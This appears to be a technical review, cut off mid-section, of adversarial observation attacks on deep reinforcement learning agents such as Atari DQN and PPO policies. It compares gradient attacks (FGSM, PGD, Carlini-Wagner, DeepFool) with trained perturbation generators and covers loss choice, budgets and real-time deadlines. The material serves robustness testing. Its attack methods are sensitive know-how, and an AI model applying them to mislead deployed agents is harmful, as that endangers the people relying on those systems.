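# Fast Adversarial Inputs from Trained Generators, Compared with Iterative Gradient Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies

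## What is attacked, and how much time there is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act in an environment. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The function that maps its observations to actions is called the policy, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. Neural networks have a well-documented weakness to small, deliberately chosen changes in their input, which can completely change the output even when a person cannot tell the two inputs apart. Anyone who can alter an agent's observations can therefore make it act badly without changing the agent or its environment.

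Attackers have two main ways to find a change to an observation that misleads a policy. An iterative gradient attack needs no preparation and computes a new change for every observation by taking repeated gradient steps through the policy. Attackers can also train a second network, called a generator, in advance. Training takes time, but the generator then produces each change in one pass, which takes very little computation. Engineers use both methods on their own policies to find out how fragile a policy is before they rely on it.

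### One decision of an Atari agent

Most of the experiments use Atari 2600 games running in an emulator, and the usual agent is based on the deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The emulator produces 60 colour frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. A preprocessing step converts each frame to greyscale and reduces it to 84 by 84 pixels. The agent's observation is a stack of the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each observation therefore contains 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers, which experimenters usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes an Atari network with the same input.

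In one forward pass, the stack goes through a few layers of the network, which outputs a number for each available action. There are between 4 and 18 actions, depending on the game. Each number is a Q-value, the network's estimate of the return that follows from taking that action now. The return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, which in Atari means one game from start to finish. Training discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, but attack evaluations normally use the undiscounted total. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value and holds it for a few frames, commonly four, before deciding again, so it makes about 15 decisions a second.

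Other algorithms that recur in this literature, such as A3C, TRPO and PPO, train policies that output a probability for each action instead of a Q-value. An attack on such a policy lowers the probability of the preferred action, whereas an attack on a DQN lowers that action's Q-value relative to the others.

An attack on observations changes the frames an Atari agent receives but leaves the state of the game unchanged. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the game's true state as 1,024 bits of memory, from which the emulator draws each frame. The agent never reads this memory. Papers on Atari attacks often write *s*, for state, when they mean the stack of frames.

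### What the attacker may do

The attacker adds a perturbation to the observation before it reaches the policy. A budget, ε, limits the perturbation's size. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ limit, no pixel may change by more than ε, though all 28,224 may change at once. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so a budget of 0.01 allows a change of about two and a half grey levels. Other rules limit the total change instead, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels. In one example from the paddle-and-ball game Pong, the best perturbation under such a rule drew a fake ball below the real one.

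A white-box attacker has access to the policy's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker lacks this access. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) divides black-box attackers by whether they may query the policy, that is, submit inputs and read the outputs. An attacker with query access can estimate gradients from the outputs, while one without it has to build the perturbation against a substitute policy and hope that it transfers. A test report that claims "black-box" success is incomplete unless it specifies whether the attacker could query the policy.

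An untargeted attack changes the policy's action to any other action, while a targeted attack changes it to a specific wrong one, such as the action with the lowest Q-value. Some authors use "targeted" for attacks that steer the agent into a particular situation over many steps.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the attack its standard formal statement. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent's task, in which an action *a* taken in state *s* leads to a next state *s′* with probability p(s′ | s, a) and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). They add an adversary ν. In each state *s* the adversary picks a substitute ν(s) from a set B(s) of allowed ones, typically everything within ε of the original. The policy π chooses its action from the substitute, by π(a | ν(s)). The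 environment then moves on from the true *s*, as it always did. The policy's parameters stay frozen throughout, and the adversary wants the lowest expected return. The value V(s) of a state under the strongest adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

The minimum is over observations rather than actions because the attacker can choose only which of the allowed images the agent receives. Some harmful actions may be out of reach because no allowed image leads the agent to take them. The term γ V(s′) accounts for what happens after the current step, so the best perturbation now depends on how much damage will be possible from the next state.

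Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this equation converges to the true worst case for a fixed policy. The worst case can therefore be computed for a small table of states. Nobody can carry out the minimisation exactly over 28,224 continuous pixel values, so every practical attack, gradient-based or generated, approximates it. This means the loss measured under any one attack is a lower bound on the loss the worst attacker could cause.

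Their smallest example has three states. The policy that is optimal without an attacker earns no reward when the attacker shows it state 2 in place of state 1, and state 1 in place of the other two. A random policy earns less without an attack, but the attack doesn't affect it because it ignores its observations. So a high score on clean observations is not evidence of robustness.

### Why this is not image classification again

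The methods come from work on image classifiers, where any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that success against an agent is the amount of reward the attacker takes away, and a changed action may take away none. They give two examples from a game of Pong. At time step 25 the ball is far from the paddle, and a perturbation has no effect on the score. At time step 84 the ball is arriving, and a small perturbation changes the agent's action from "up" to "down", so it misses. Pong also has six actions but only three distinct effects (up, down and nothing), so a test that counts changed actions will count a switch between two versions of "up" as a success.

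Most attacks try to change the action at each step, because that is easy to compute and has some theoretical support. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest shift the perturbation can cause in the policy's action probabilities, so a small enough shift guarantees a small loss. But the constant is very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, while any two discounted returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. Once a perturbation can shift the probabilities by a little over one per cent, the bound no longer limits the loss. The rate of changed actions is useful for debugging an attack, but a tester still has to play the games out and measure the return.

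The other difference is that an agent's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's answers don't affect which image it sees next. One wrong move can put the agent in a state it rarely saw in training, and the harm may continue after the perturbation stops. The attacker also has to choose which steps to attack, and an episode of L steps has 2^L possible schedules. Lin and colleagues attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action over another. Across five Atari games, this reduced reward as much as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks. They also led agents to a preselected state in more than 70% of attempts by predicting future frames and inducing a planned sequence of actions.

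An attack that treats each frame as a separate classification problem ignores all this. It still often works, because an agent that errs at every step also errs at the important ones. But it can miss a sequence of perturbations that takes less effort or does more damage, so a policy that survives it has passed a weaker test than the one in the formal model.

### The first demonstrations

Two groups reported the vulnerability at about the same time, in early 2017. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm they trained five policies, kept at most three of the best, and averaged the score over ten games. At every step they added a perturbation computed with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM),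 which takes a single gradient step. Perturbations with a budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. The DQN policies were the most vulnerable, but the attack worked against all three algorithms. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game reduced the return less, but still considerably.

A budget of 0.001 is a quarter of one grey level. Huang and colleagues note that the altered frames become identical to the originals when stored as 8-bit images. The network's sensitivity to such small changes is striking, but their size also limits the threat. An attacker has to add the perturbation after the software has converted the frame into fractional numbers, because an ordinary 8-bit video feed would round it away.

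Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested whether a policy is simply sensitive to any disturbance. They compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent playing Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 did the agent little harm, while FGSM succeeded at far lower levels, so the direction of the change matters and its size alone explains little. They also tried attacking only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high, just before it expected to score. About 120 such perturbations in a game did much more damage than 125 added at every tenth frame regardless of that estimate. Computing a new perturbation only at every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between was as effective as computing one for each frame, evidently because neighbouring frames are similar enough for the same perturbation to work.

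Kos and Song tested one algorithm on one game in a short workshop paper, so their details should not carry much weight alone, but the main finding does not depend on them. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, repeated the comparison on three games and three algorithms. Random noise within a budget of 0.01 caused no significant drop in score, while FGSM at 0.01 took a DQN agent in Pong from +21, the best possible score, to −21, the worst. All of these experiments used a one-step method that Huang and colleagues chose because it needs little computation, knowing that it would be somewhat less successful.

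### Two meanings of "fast enough"

Speed matters to a live attacker because the game does not wait. At 60 frames a second a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds, and the agent needs part of that interval to run its own network and act. Tekgul and Marchal therefore define the attacker's allowance as

T_max = 1 / (frame rate) − (response time).

The attacker had 16.3 milliseconds per frame against the DQN agent in Pong and 7.9 milliseconds in two simulated robot tasks, which run on a faster clock. The DQN agent decides only at every fourth frame, but this does not give the attacker more time, because the input includes the newest frame and the attacker cannot start on it before it exists. One FGSM step took 1.3 milliseconds on the hardware used, so the deadline leaves time for a gradient step but not for long optimisation on each frame.

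A live attacker also faces restrictions that a faster processor would not remove. The attacker cannot rewind the game, so it cannot try several perturbations on the same moment and keep the best. When a new frame arrives, the agent already holds the earlier ones in memory. A perturbation computed for the whole stack has to alter those stored frames too, which requires write access to the agent's memory. Tekgul and Marchal consider this a drawback of FGSM, despite its speed.

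Researchers use "real-time" in different senses. Xiao and colleagues apply it to an attack that averages gradients over the opening frames of an episode and then adds one fixed perturbation to all the rest. Tekgul and Marchal timed the same attack on Pong at 5.3 seconds, over 300 times the time allowed, and classed it as too slow. Adding the finished perturbation takes almost no time, but computing it mid-game means freezing the game or letting many frames go by. Whether the attack counts as real-time depends on whether the deadline applies to that one-off computation.

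A tester working in simulation has no deadline, because the emulator advances only when the program tells it to. An attack can spend a minute on one frame without affecting the game. The tester can also save a position and return to it, and usually has the policy's parameters. The main constraint is total computing time. Kos and Song's figure of 125 perturbations at every tenth frame implies about 1,250 frames in a game. Attacking every frame in ten games at each of five budgets then requires 62,500 perturbations. At 1.3 milliseconds each, they take under a minute and a half to compute. At one second each, which is plausible for a thorough search, they take more than 17 hours per policy, and the tester may have twenty policies to compare.

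The same generator can be fast for a live attacker and slow for a tester. The attacker trains it beforehand, so only its single pass has to fit between two frames. The tester has to count the training time too, and count it again if a new policy needs a new generator.

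## Gradient attacks on a policy, step by step

A white-box attacker can compute how fast the policy's output changes as each of the 28,224 input numbers increases. These rates of change form the gradient with respect to the observation. Computing the gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the output, followed by a backward pass. The number of passes is a measure of computation that doesn't depend on the hardware.

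FGSM, projected gradient descent (PGD), the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool all use this gradient. They are the methods a generator has to match.

### One step, and why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM for image classifiers. The attacker chooses a loss J that rises as the network's output gets worse, then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises J:

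δ = ε · sign(∇ₛ J(s)).

The sign function keeps the direction of each pixel's change and discards its size. The method costs one forward and one backward pass.

Huang and colleagues adapted the loss to policies. They treated the preferred action a* as the correct label and used J = −log π(a* | s), which grows as the probability of a* falls. A DQN outputs no probabilities, and its choice of the highest Q-value has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. For the attack only, they converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax,

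π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T),

with the temperature T set to 1.

Such a crude step works because the input has so many pixels. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a perturbation matching the sign of every weight changes the output by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.001, m = 0.01 and n = 28,224, the output moves by 0.28, although each pixel contributes only 0.00001. That is enough to change the action of any agent whose best two Q-values are less than 0.28 apart. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical total is ε × m × √n, or about 0.0017. The aligned perturbation therefore has √n = 168 times the effect of random noise of the same size, which explains why noise did so little in the early experiments on Atari agents.

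For a purely linear model, no perturbation within the budget does more damage than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 0.25 to raise a linear classifier's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

Huang and colleagues also ran FGSM under limits on the total change, setting each limit just large enough to allow a change of ε in every pixel. At ε = 0.001, their ℓ2 limit (on the root of the summed squares) is 0.168, and an attacker could apply all of that change to a single pixel. Their ℓ1 limit (on the summed absolute changes) is 28.2, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. For the same ε, the ℓ1 attack reduced scores the most, so two results at ε = 0.001 are comparable only if both used the same kind of limit.

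### Several steps

Deep networks are only approximately linear, and only near the original observation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined image classifiers along straight lines through their input space and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The gradient at the original observation can therefore be a poor guide to the network's behavior a full ε away, particularly in the FGSM direction.

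A one-dimensional example shows the consequence. Let δ be the distance moved in some direction, and let the preferred action's lead over its nearest rival be

g(δ) = |δ − 0.04| − 0.01,

with a budget of 0.1. The lead is 0.03 at the start, and the action changes wherever g is negative, which means between 0.03 and 0.05. The gradient at zero correctly indicates that increasing δ lowers the lead. FGSM then moves the whole way to 0.1, where the lead is 0.05 and the action stands. Two steps of 0.02 reach 0.04, where the lead is −0.01 and the action flips.

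FGSM would have succeeded here with a budget of 0.04. It failed with a larger budget, even though that budget still allowed every perturbation the smaller one did. If an agent's return recovers as ε grows, that is reason to suspect a flaw in the attack before concluding that the policy is robust.

PGD takes the smaller steps. After each one it recomputes the gradient and clips the total change back into the budget:

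δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇ J(s + δₖ)), −ε, ε).

Here α is the step size, and implementations also clip the pixels to their valid range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard strong attack on image classifiers. They usually started it from a random point within the budget. FGSM is the special case with one step, no random start and α = ε. PGD with K steps requires K forward and K backward passes.

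### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool search for the smallest perturbation that changes the output, with no fixed limit on its size. The tester compares that size with ε afterwards.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack. With Q-values in place of a classifier's scores, and t as the action the attacker wants, it minimises

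‖s̃ − s‖₂² + c · max( max over a ≠ t of Q(s̃, a) − Q(s̃, t), −κ ).

The left-hand term keeps the altered observation s̃ close to the original. The right-hand term falls as the Q-value of action t rises relative to the highest Q-value among the other actions, and stops falling once t leads by κ. Writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising over w keeps the pixel between 0 and 1. The margin κ is in the units of the Q-values, so a setting that suits a classifier may be unattainable for an agent whose Q-values differ by hundredths.

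The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and nobody knows the right value in advance. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) runs the whole minimisation for one value of c, keeps the result if it succeeds with a smaller perturbation than before, then adjusts c and starts again. Trying B values of c with I iterations each takes B × I forward and B × I backward passes.

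DeepFool, as Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes it, repeatedly projects the input onto the nearest decision boundary of a linear approximation to the network. For a policy, let hₐ be the preferred action's lead over a rival action a at the current point. If the network were linear, that lead would vanish at a distance of hₐ / ‖∇hₐ‖₂. The attack picks the rival with the shortest distance and updates

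δ ← δ − hₐ ∇hₐ / ‖∇hₐ‖₂²,

repeating until the action changes. For a policy that outputs probabilities, their logarithms replace the Q-values. In the one-dimensional example, the first update lands on 0.03, exactly at the edge of the interval, and a slight overshoot flips the action. Each iteration needs a backward pass for every rival action, which makes 17 in a game with 18 actions. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) refines the idea by pulling each step back towards the original input, at a cost of two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration.

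| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 of each |
| PGD, K steps from R starting points | R × K | R × K | 7 steps, 50 starts: 350 of each |
| Carlini-Wagner, B values of c, I iterations | B × I | B × I | 10 values, 300 iterations: 3,000 of each |
| DeepFool, I iterations, A actions | I | I × (A − 1) | 5 iterations, 6 actions: 5 and 25 |

These counts leave out the final pass that checks whether the action has changed.

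Carlini-Wagner takes more computation than PGD but can find weaknesses that PGD misses. Zhang and colleagues had trained DQN agents to resist perturbations of up to 1/255 and had shown that they withstood PGD. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, used Carlini-Wagner to find smaller perturbations that still changed such agents' preferred actions. Her criterion was a changed action, so the result shows that the PGD test missed weaknesses, but not how much an attacker could reduce the agents' return by exploiting them. DeepFool is a weaker test of return because it targets the nearest rival action, which is often the agent's second choice and may be almost as good as the first.

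### What the attack should maximise

The update rule searches for an input that meets the goal set by the loss. Huang and colleagues use a loss that lowers the probability of the policy's preferred action. This loss requires only the policy, but it does not control which action replaces the preferred one.

The attacker can instead raise the probability of a chosen bad action, usually the one with the lowest Q-value, by minimising −log π(a_bad | s + δ). Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared both losses on PPO agents, using seven PGD steps and a budget of four grey levels. An ordinary agent averaged 2,836 points in Space Invaders. Lowering the probability of its preferred action reduced this to 133, and raising the probability of its least likely action reduced it to 68. The second loss was also stronger in Boxing and Carnival, but against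 agents trained to resist attacks it was weaker in seven of nine combinations of game and training method. This is probably because the budget was often too small to make the agent choose the worst action, and the attack kept pushing towards that action even when it could have achieved a less harmful change.

A critic offers a more graded target. A critic is a network that estimates the return from each action, and a DQN serves as its own. The attacker minimises

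Σₐ π(a | s + δ) Q(s, a).

The attack adds the perturbation δ only to the policy's input, while Q still receives the true observation s. If an implementation feeds s + δ to both, the attack may only lower the critic's estimates without changing the agent's actions. For example, a DQN chooses the same action if every Q-value falls by the same amount.

Wang derives a version that needs no critic, in which the attacker maximises −Σₐ π(a | s + δ) log π(a | s). It is equivalent to the critic loss if the policy is optimal and its probabilities are a softmax of its Q-values. In his tests, it usually did the most damage to the resistant agents. The loss in his pseudocode has the opposite sign from the one in his derivation, so anyone who copies the pseudocode will push the agent towards its preferred action.

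Zhang and colleagues proposed maximising the change in the whole action distribution, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π(· | s) and π(· | s + δ). This works for continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, where "the second-best action" has no clear meaning. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its gradient there is also zero. FGSM or PGD therefore cannot move from the unaltered observation and needs a random start.

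The choice of loss can matter more than the optimiser. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked PPO agents in simulated robot tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, the agent's average reward was 7,102 without an attack and 5,336 under random noise. The critic attack did less harm than noise, leaving the agent with 5,584. The KL attack reduced the reward to 1,799, and an attack using a critic specially trained to be reliable near the agent's usual actions reduced it to 339. In Hopper, a one-legged task, the KL attack did more harm than the attack using the specially trained critic, with rewards of 1,868 and 2,808 respectively, so no single loss is a safe default across tasks.

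None of these losses fully accounts for long-run reward. Making the preferred action less likely and maximising the KL divergence both ignore consequences. Targeting a bad action or following a critic takes consequences into account, but the Q-values are calculated for an agent that is not attacked after the current step. An action that looks harmless by its Q-value may therefore lead to a state where the next perturbation is disastrous. Qiaoben and colleagues address this by training a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible, then using PGD to make the victim imitate it. Attackers that learn about long-run reward in this way need access to the environment as well as gradients.

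### How to avoid a weak baseline

Poorly chosen PGD settings can make a mediocre generator look impressive in a comparison. In the one-dimensional example, ten steps of 0.001 reach only 0.01, a tenth of the budget, and the action never changes. Steps of 0.06 also fail, because the search alternates between 0 and 0.06.

K × α should at least exceed ε when PGD starts from the original observation. It should exceed 2ε from a random start, since a pixel may have to cross the whole allowed range. Wang's seven steps of two grey levels could cover 14 levels, and the allowed range was eight. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) note that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to step size. By drawing the step size at random, they got better results than standard PGD on two image datasets with the same amount of computation.

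Adding steps helps only up to a point. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on image classifiers levelled off after a small number of iterations, and *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports only a marginal difference between 100 and 1,000 steps. The attacker can also use restarts, running PGD from several random points and keeping the best result. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses, which suggests that one run is usually enough. But restarts sometimes matter. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a classifier whose accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack grew to 100 steps. With 1,000 restarts added, it fell to 52.9% on a subset of the test images.

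Restarts may matter more for policies, because perturbations with equal loss can lead to different actions. Wang ran PGD from 50 random points on each of 50,000 observations. On ordinary PPO agents, the resulting action distributions often differed greatly between starting points. The restart with the highest loss may therefore not be the one that harms the agent most. If the policy samples its actions, the tester should compare action probabilities across restarts instead of sampled actions, or some restarts will appear to succeed by luck. The tester should also check whether the attack uses a random start, since this is optional in the PGD code that the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents.

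Ten-step PGD does not always reduce an agent's return more than FGSM does. Qiaoben and colleagues tested both attacks on DQN, A2C and PPO agents in four Atari games, under an ℓ2 limit. Their results allow 28 comparisons using the losses from earlier work. The agent's average score was lower under PGD than under FGSM in 12 of them, higher in 14 and the same in two. Each average covers only five episodes, so many of the differences mean little. Some are large, though. With the critic loss, an A2C agent in Q\*bert scored 168 against FGSM and 437 against PGD. Once the action has changed, further steps raise the loss but do not necessarily reduce the reward any further. The extra steps did help against the DQN agents when the attack pushed them to imitate the policy trained to lose. The Q\*bert score fell from 194 with FGSM to 14 with PGD, and the BeamRider score from 308 to 7. A fair baseline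 for a generator should therefore include both FGSM and PGD, each with several losses, and the final comparison should be based on return.

Korkmaz's 2024 study used a wider set of attacks on Atari agents: Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, an elastic-net variant that also penalises the ℓ1 size of the change, and an iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. She extracted the main direction of sensitivity from the frames of each attacked game and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well it accounted for the sensitivities in an ordinary game. In Pong, the direction from a second ordinary game scored 0.49, compared with 0.34 for the momentum attack and 0.04 for Carlini-Wagner. Attacked agents also visit different positions, which explains some of the difference, but the spread between attacks is a good reason to run more than one kind.

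Recent work on image models still uses restarts mainly as a check. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD from three random points per image. The attacks succeeded more often, but the same network design remained the more vulnerable of the two. So a somewhat weak attack can still rank two policies correctly if it is equally weak against both. But poor tuning can skew a comparison of PGD with a generator, because it weakens only one of the two attacks.

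### Attacking at chosen moments

To time their attacks, Lin and colleagues measured the strength of the agent's preference as

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s).

They perturbed the observation only when c(s) reached a threshold β, and varied β to find the lowest attack rate that did as much damage as attacking every frame. On the chosen frames they ran a version of Carlini-Wagner with the least preferred action as its target, stopping once the largest pixel change fell below 0.007. Computing c(s) takes one forward pass, so an attack on a quarter of the frames can run about four times as many gradient steps per attacked frame with the same total computation.

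For a DQN, c(s) depends on the softmax temperature, which Lin and colleagues set to 1. Suppose one of six actions has a Q-value of 1.00 and the other five have 0.95. Then c(s) is less than 0.01, even if that gap decides the game. A threshold β that works for one agent may never trigger an attack on another, so the tester has to calibrate it for each policy and report the resulting attack rate.

An attack can also do more damage by leaving a frame alone. Qiaoben and colleagues construct a small grid in which the best and worst routes pass through the same square and then turn right. An attack that changes every action stops the agent from turning right there, which keeps it away from the penalty. Skipping that frame would let the agent take the step the attacker needs. Lin and colleagues' threshold does not solve this problem, because it measures how strongly the agent prefers an action, not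 where the action leads.

Their method for steering an agent to a preselected state plans several actions ahead. A video-prediction network predicts the frames that would follow 2,000 candidate action sequences. The attacker keeps the 400 sequences that end closest to the goal, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats the process. The attacker then uses the Carlini-Wagner method to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the new frame. Replanning limits the effect of a failed perturbation. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games, over horizons of less than 40 steps. It succeeded less often in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate.

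## Training a generator when the policy's gradients are available

PGD starts from scratch on every frame, even though neighbouring frames are often similar enough to share a perturbation. Training a generator solves the attack problem for thousands of observations together and stores the solution in the generator's weights. The attacker needs the policy's gradients only while training the generator.

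### One optimisation in place of many

An iterative attack solves a separate problem for each observation *s*:

δ\*(s) = argmax over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(s + δ).

Training a generator G with weights θ solves a single problem:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[ J(s + G_θ(s)) ], with ‖G_θ(s)‖∞ ≤ ε for every s.

J is the same attack loss in both problems, and E is the average over the observations the agent is likely to see. In the per-observation problem, the attacker has to find the 28,224 numbers of a new perturbation for each frame, while in the generator's problem the attacker has to find the generator's weights only once.

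*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) surveys this technique across many fields. It is called "amortized" because it spreads the computation needed for optimisation over many uses. A robot's policy network is itself an example, since in one pass it outputs an action that would otherwise require a search over all possible forces on the joints. In another example, from a model of handwritten digits, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

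The generator's output is one of the perturbations the budget allows, so its loss J cannot exceed that of the best allowed perturbation for the same observation. The difference between the two losses is the amortisation gap. It can arise because the generator is too small, training stopped early, or the observation is unlike those in the training data. Amos notes that networks of this kind tend to work best when the solution has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and is predictable from the input. A perturbation for an Atari agent has more dimensions than that, which is a reason to measure the gap rather than assume it is small.

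*Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) describes two losses for training such a network. A regression loss measures the distance between the network's output and a known solution, so the attacker would first have to run PGD on every training observation. An objective loss is J itself and needs no known solutions. The objective loss suits attacks better because an observation usually has many good perturbations. Suppose changing one pixel by +ε or by −ε would mislead the policy equally well, and PGD finds each answer half the time. A generator trained to match those answers minimises its squared error by outputting zero, which has no effect on the policy. A generator trained with the objective loss can output either answer.

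### From image classifiers to Pong

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained generators against image classifiers. They compared the idea to a development in artistic style transfer, where a trained network had replaced a gradient search on every picture. Their generator *g* takes an image *x* and outputs an altered image that the classifier *f* should assign to a chosen class *t*. Training minimises

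β · ‖g(x) − x‖₂ + ‖f(g(x)) − r(f(x), t)‖₂

summed over the training images. The left-hand term keeps the altered image close to the original. In the right-hand term, the re-ranking function *r* takes the classifier's probabilities for the original image, raises the target's to 1.5 times the highest, and divides everything by the new sum. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the third class as the target, become 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The other classes keep their order, so the generator has to change the image less than if it had to make the classifier certain of the target.

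The weight β controls the trade-off between success rate and similarity to the original input. On handwritten digits, reducing it from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one generator's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals. Baluja and Fischer needed a separate generator for each target class.

Some generators produced only a perturbation, while others redrew the whole image. On photographs, those that redrew the image fooled the classifier more often and trained more reliably. The perturbation generators often made little use of the input image, adding nearly the same pattern in the same place on every photograph. One that targeted "soccer ball" drew part of a ball in the corner of each picture.

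The weight β discourages large changes but sets no firm limit, as Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues pointed out in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They multiplied the generator's output δ by min(1, ε/‖δ‖), which shrinks any perturbation larger than the budget ε to fit within it.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second network that judges whether an image looks genuine. Their method, AdvGAN, borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce realistic images by trying to fool a discriminator. It has three losses:

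L_adv = E[ ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t) ]

L_GAN = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]

L_hinge = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) ]

The generator minimises L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge, and its updates alternate with the discriminator's. L_adv is low when the classifier assigns the altered image to the target class *t*. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is unaltered. The discriminator is trained to raise L_GAN by distinguishing altered images from real ones, which the generator makes harder in order to lower L_GAN. L_hinge is zero for perturbations with a norm below *c* and grows in proportion to any excess.

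Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the loss to see how much each contributed. With perturbations limited to 0.3 per pixel on handwritten digits, AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time. Without the discriminator, the rate fell to 91.1%. It fell to 86.2% when they also replaced the hinge with a plain penalty on the norm, similar to Baluja and Fischer's loss. The plain penalty adds to the loss even when the perturbation is well inside the limit, which probably explains part of the second drop.

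The discriminator's contribution is harder to explain. Requiring realism cannot raise the highest success rate the generator could reach within the limit, so any gain must come from training that gets closer to that maximum. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminative loss, although they were working on universal perturbations for photographs. The discriminator is useful if a person or a detector inspects the observations. In a robustness test with a fixed ε, a tester can reasonably start without one, since it adds a second network to tune and may steer the generator away from perturbations that are effective but look artificial.

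Baluja and Fischer's method was the first of these to be applied to a game-playing agent. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, placed a generator in front of a trained Pong agent and treated the two networks together as a new DQN. They trained only the generator's weights, using ordinary Q-learning and their own reward of one point whenever the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's line. The generator therefore learned perturbations that increased this reward over many steps, which most gradient attacks cannot do because they optimize a separate loss for each frame.

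Under the attack, all eight victim agents hit the centre about as often as agents trained for that goal from the start. The comparison attack used FGSM to push the victim towards the actions of a separate agent trained for the centre reward. This attack did about as well against five of the victims but much worse against the three that OpenAI had trained for longer.

Tretschk and colleagues give the budget in this experiment as ε = 10⁻⁴, but the ℓ2 limit is much larger, at 2.8, because they multiply ε by 28,224. Spread evenly, that allows a change of about four grey levels in every pixel. They found the perturbations visible, but too slight to trouble a human player.

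### The training loop

The attacker first collects observations, usually by letting the policy play normally and saving the frames. But a good Pong agent wins nearly every point, so those frames contain few losing positions, while the attack will create many. The attacker can correct for this by running more games with the partly trained generator active and adding those frames to the data. Tretschk and colleagues avoided the problem by training their generator in the running game.

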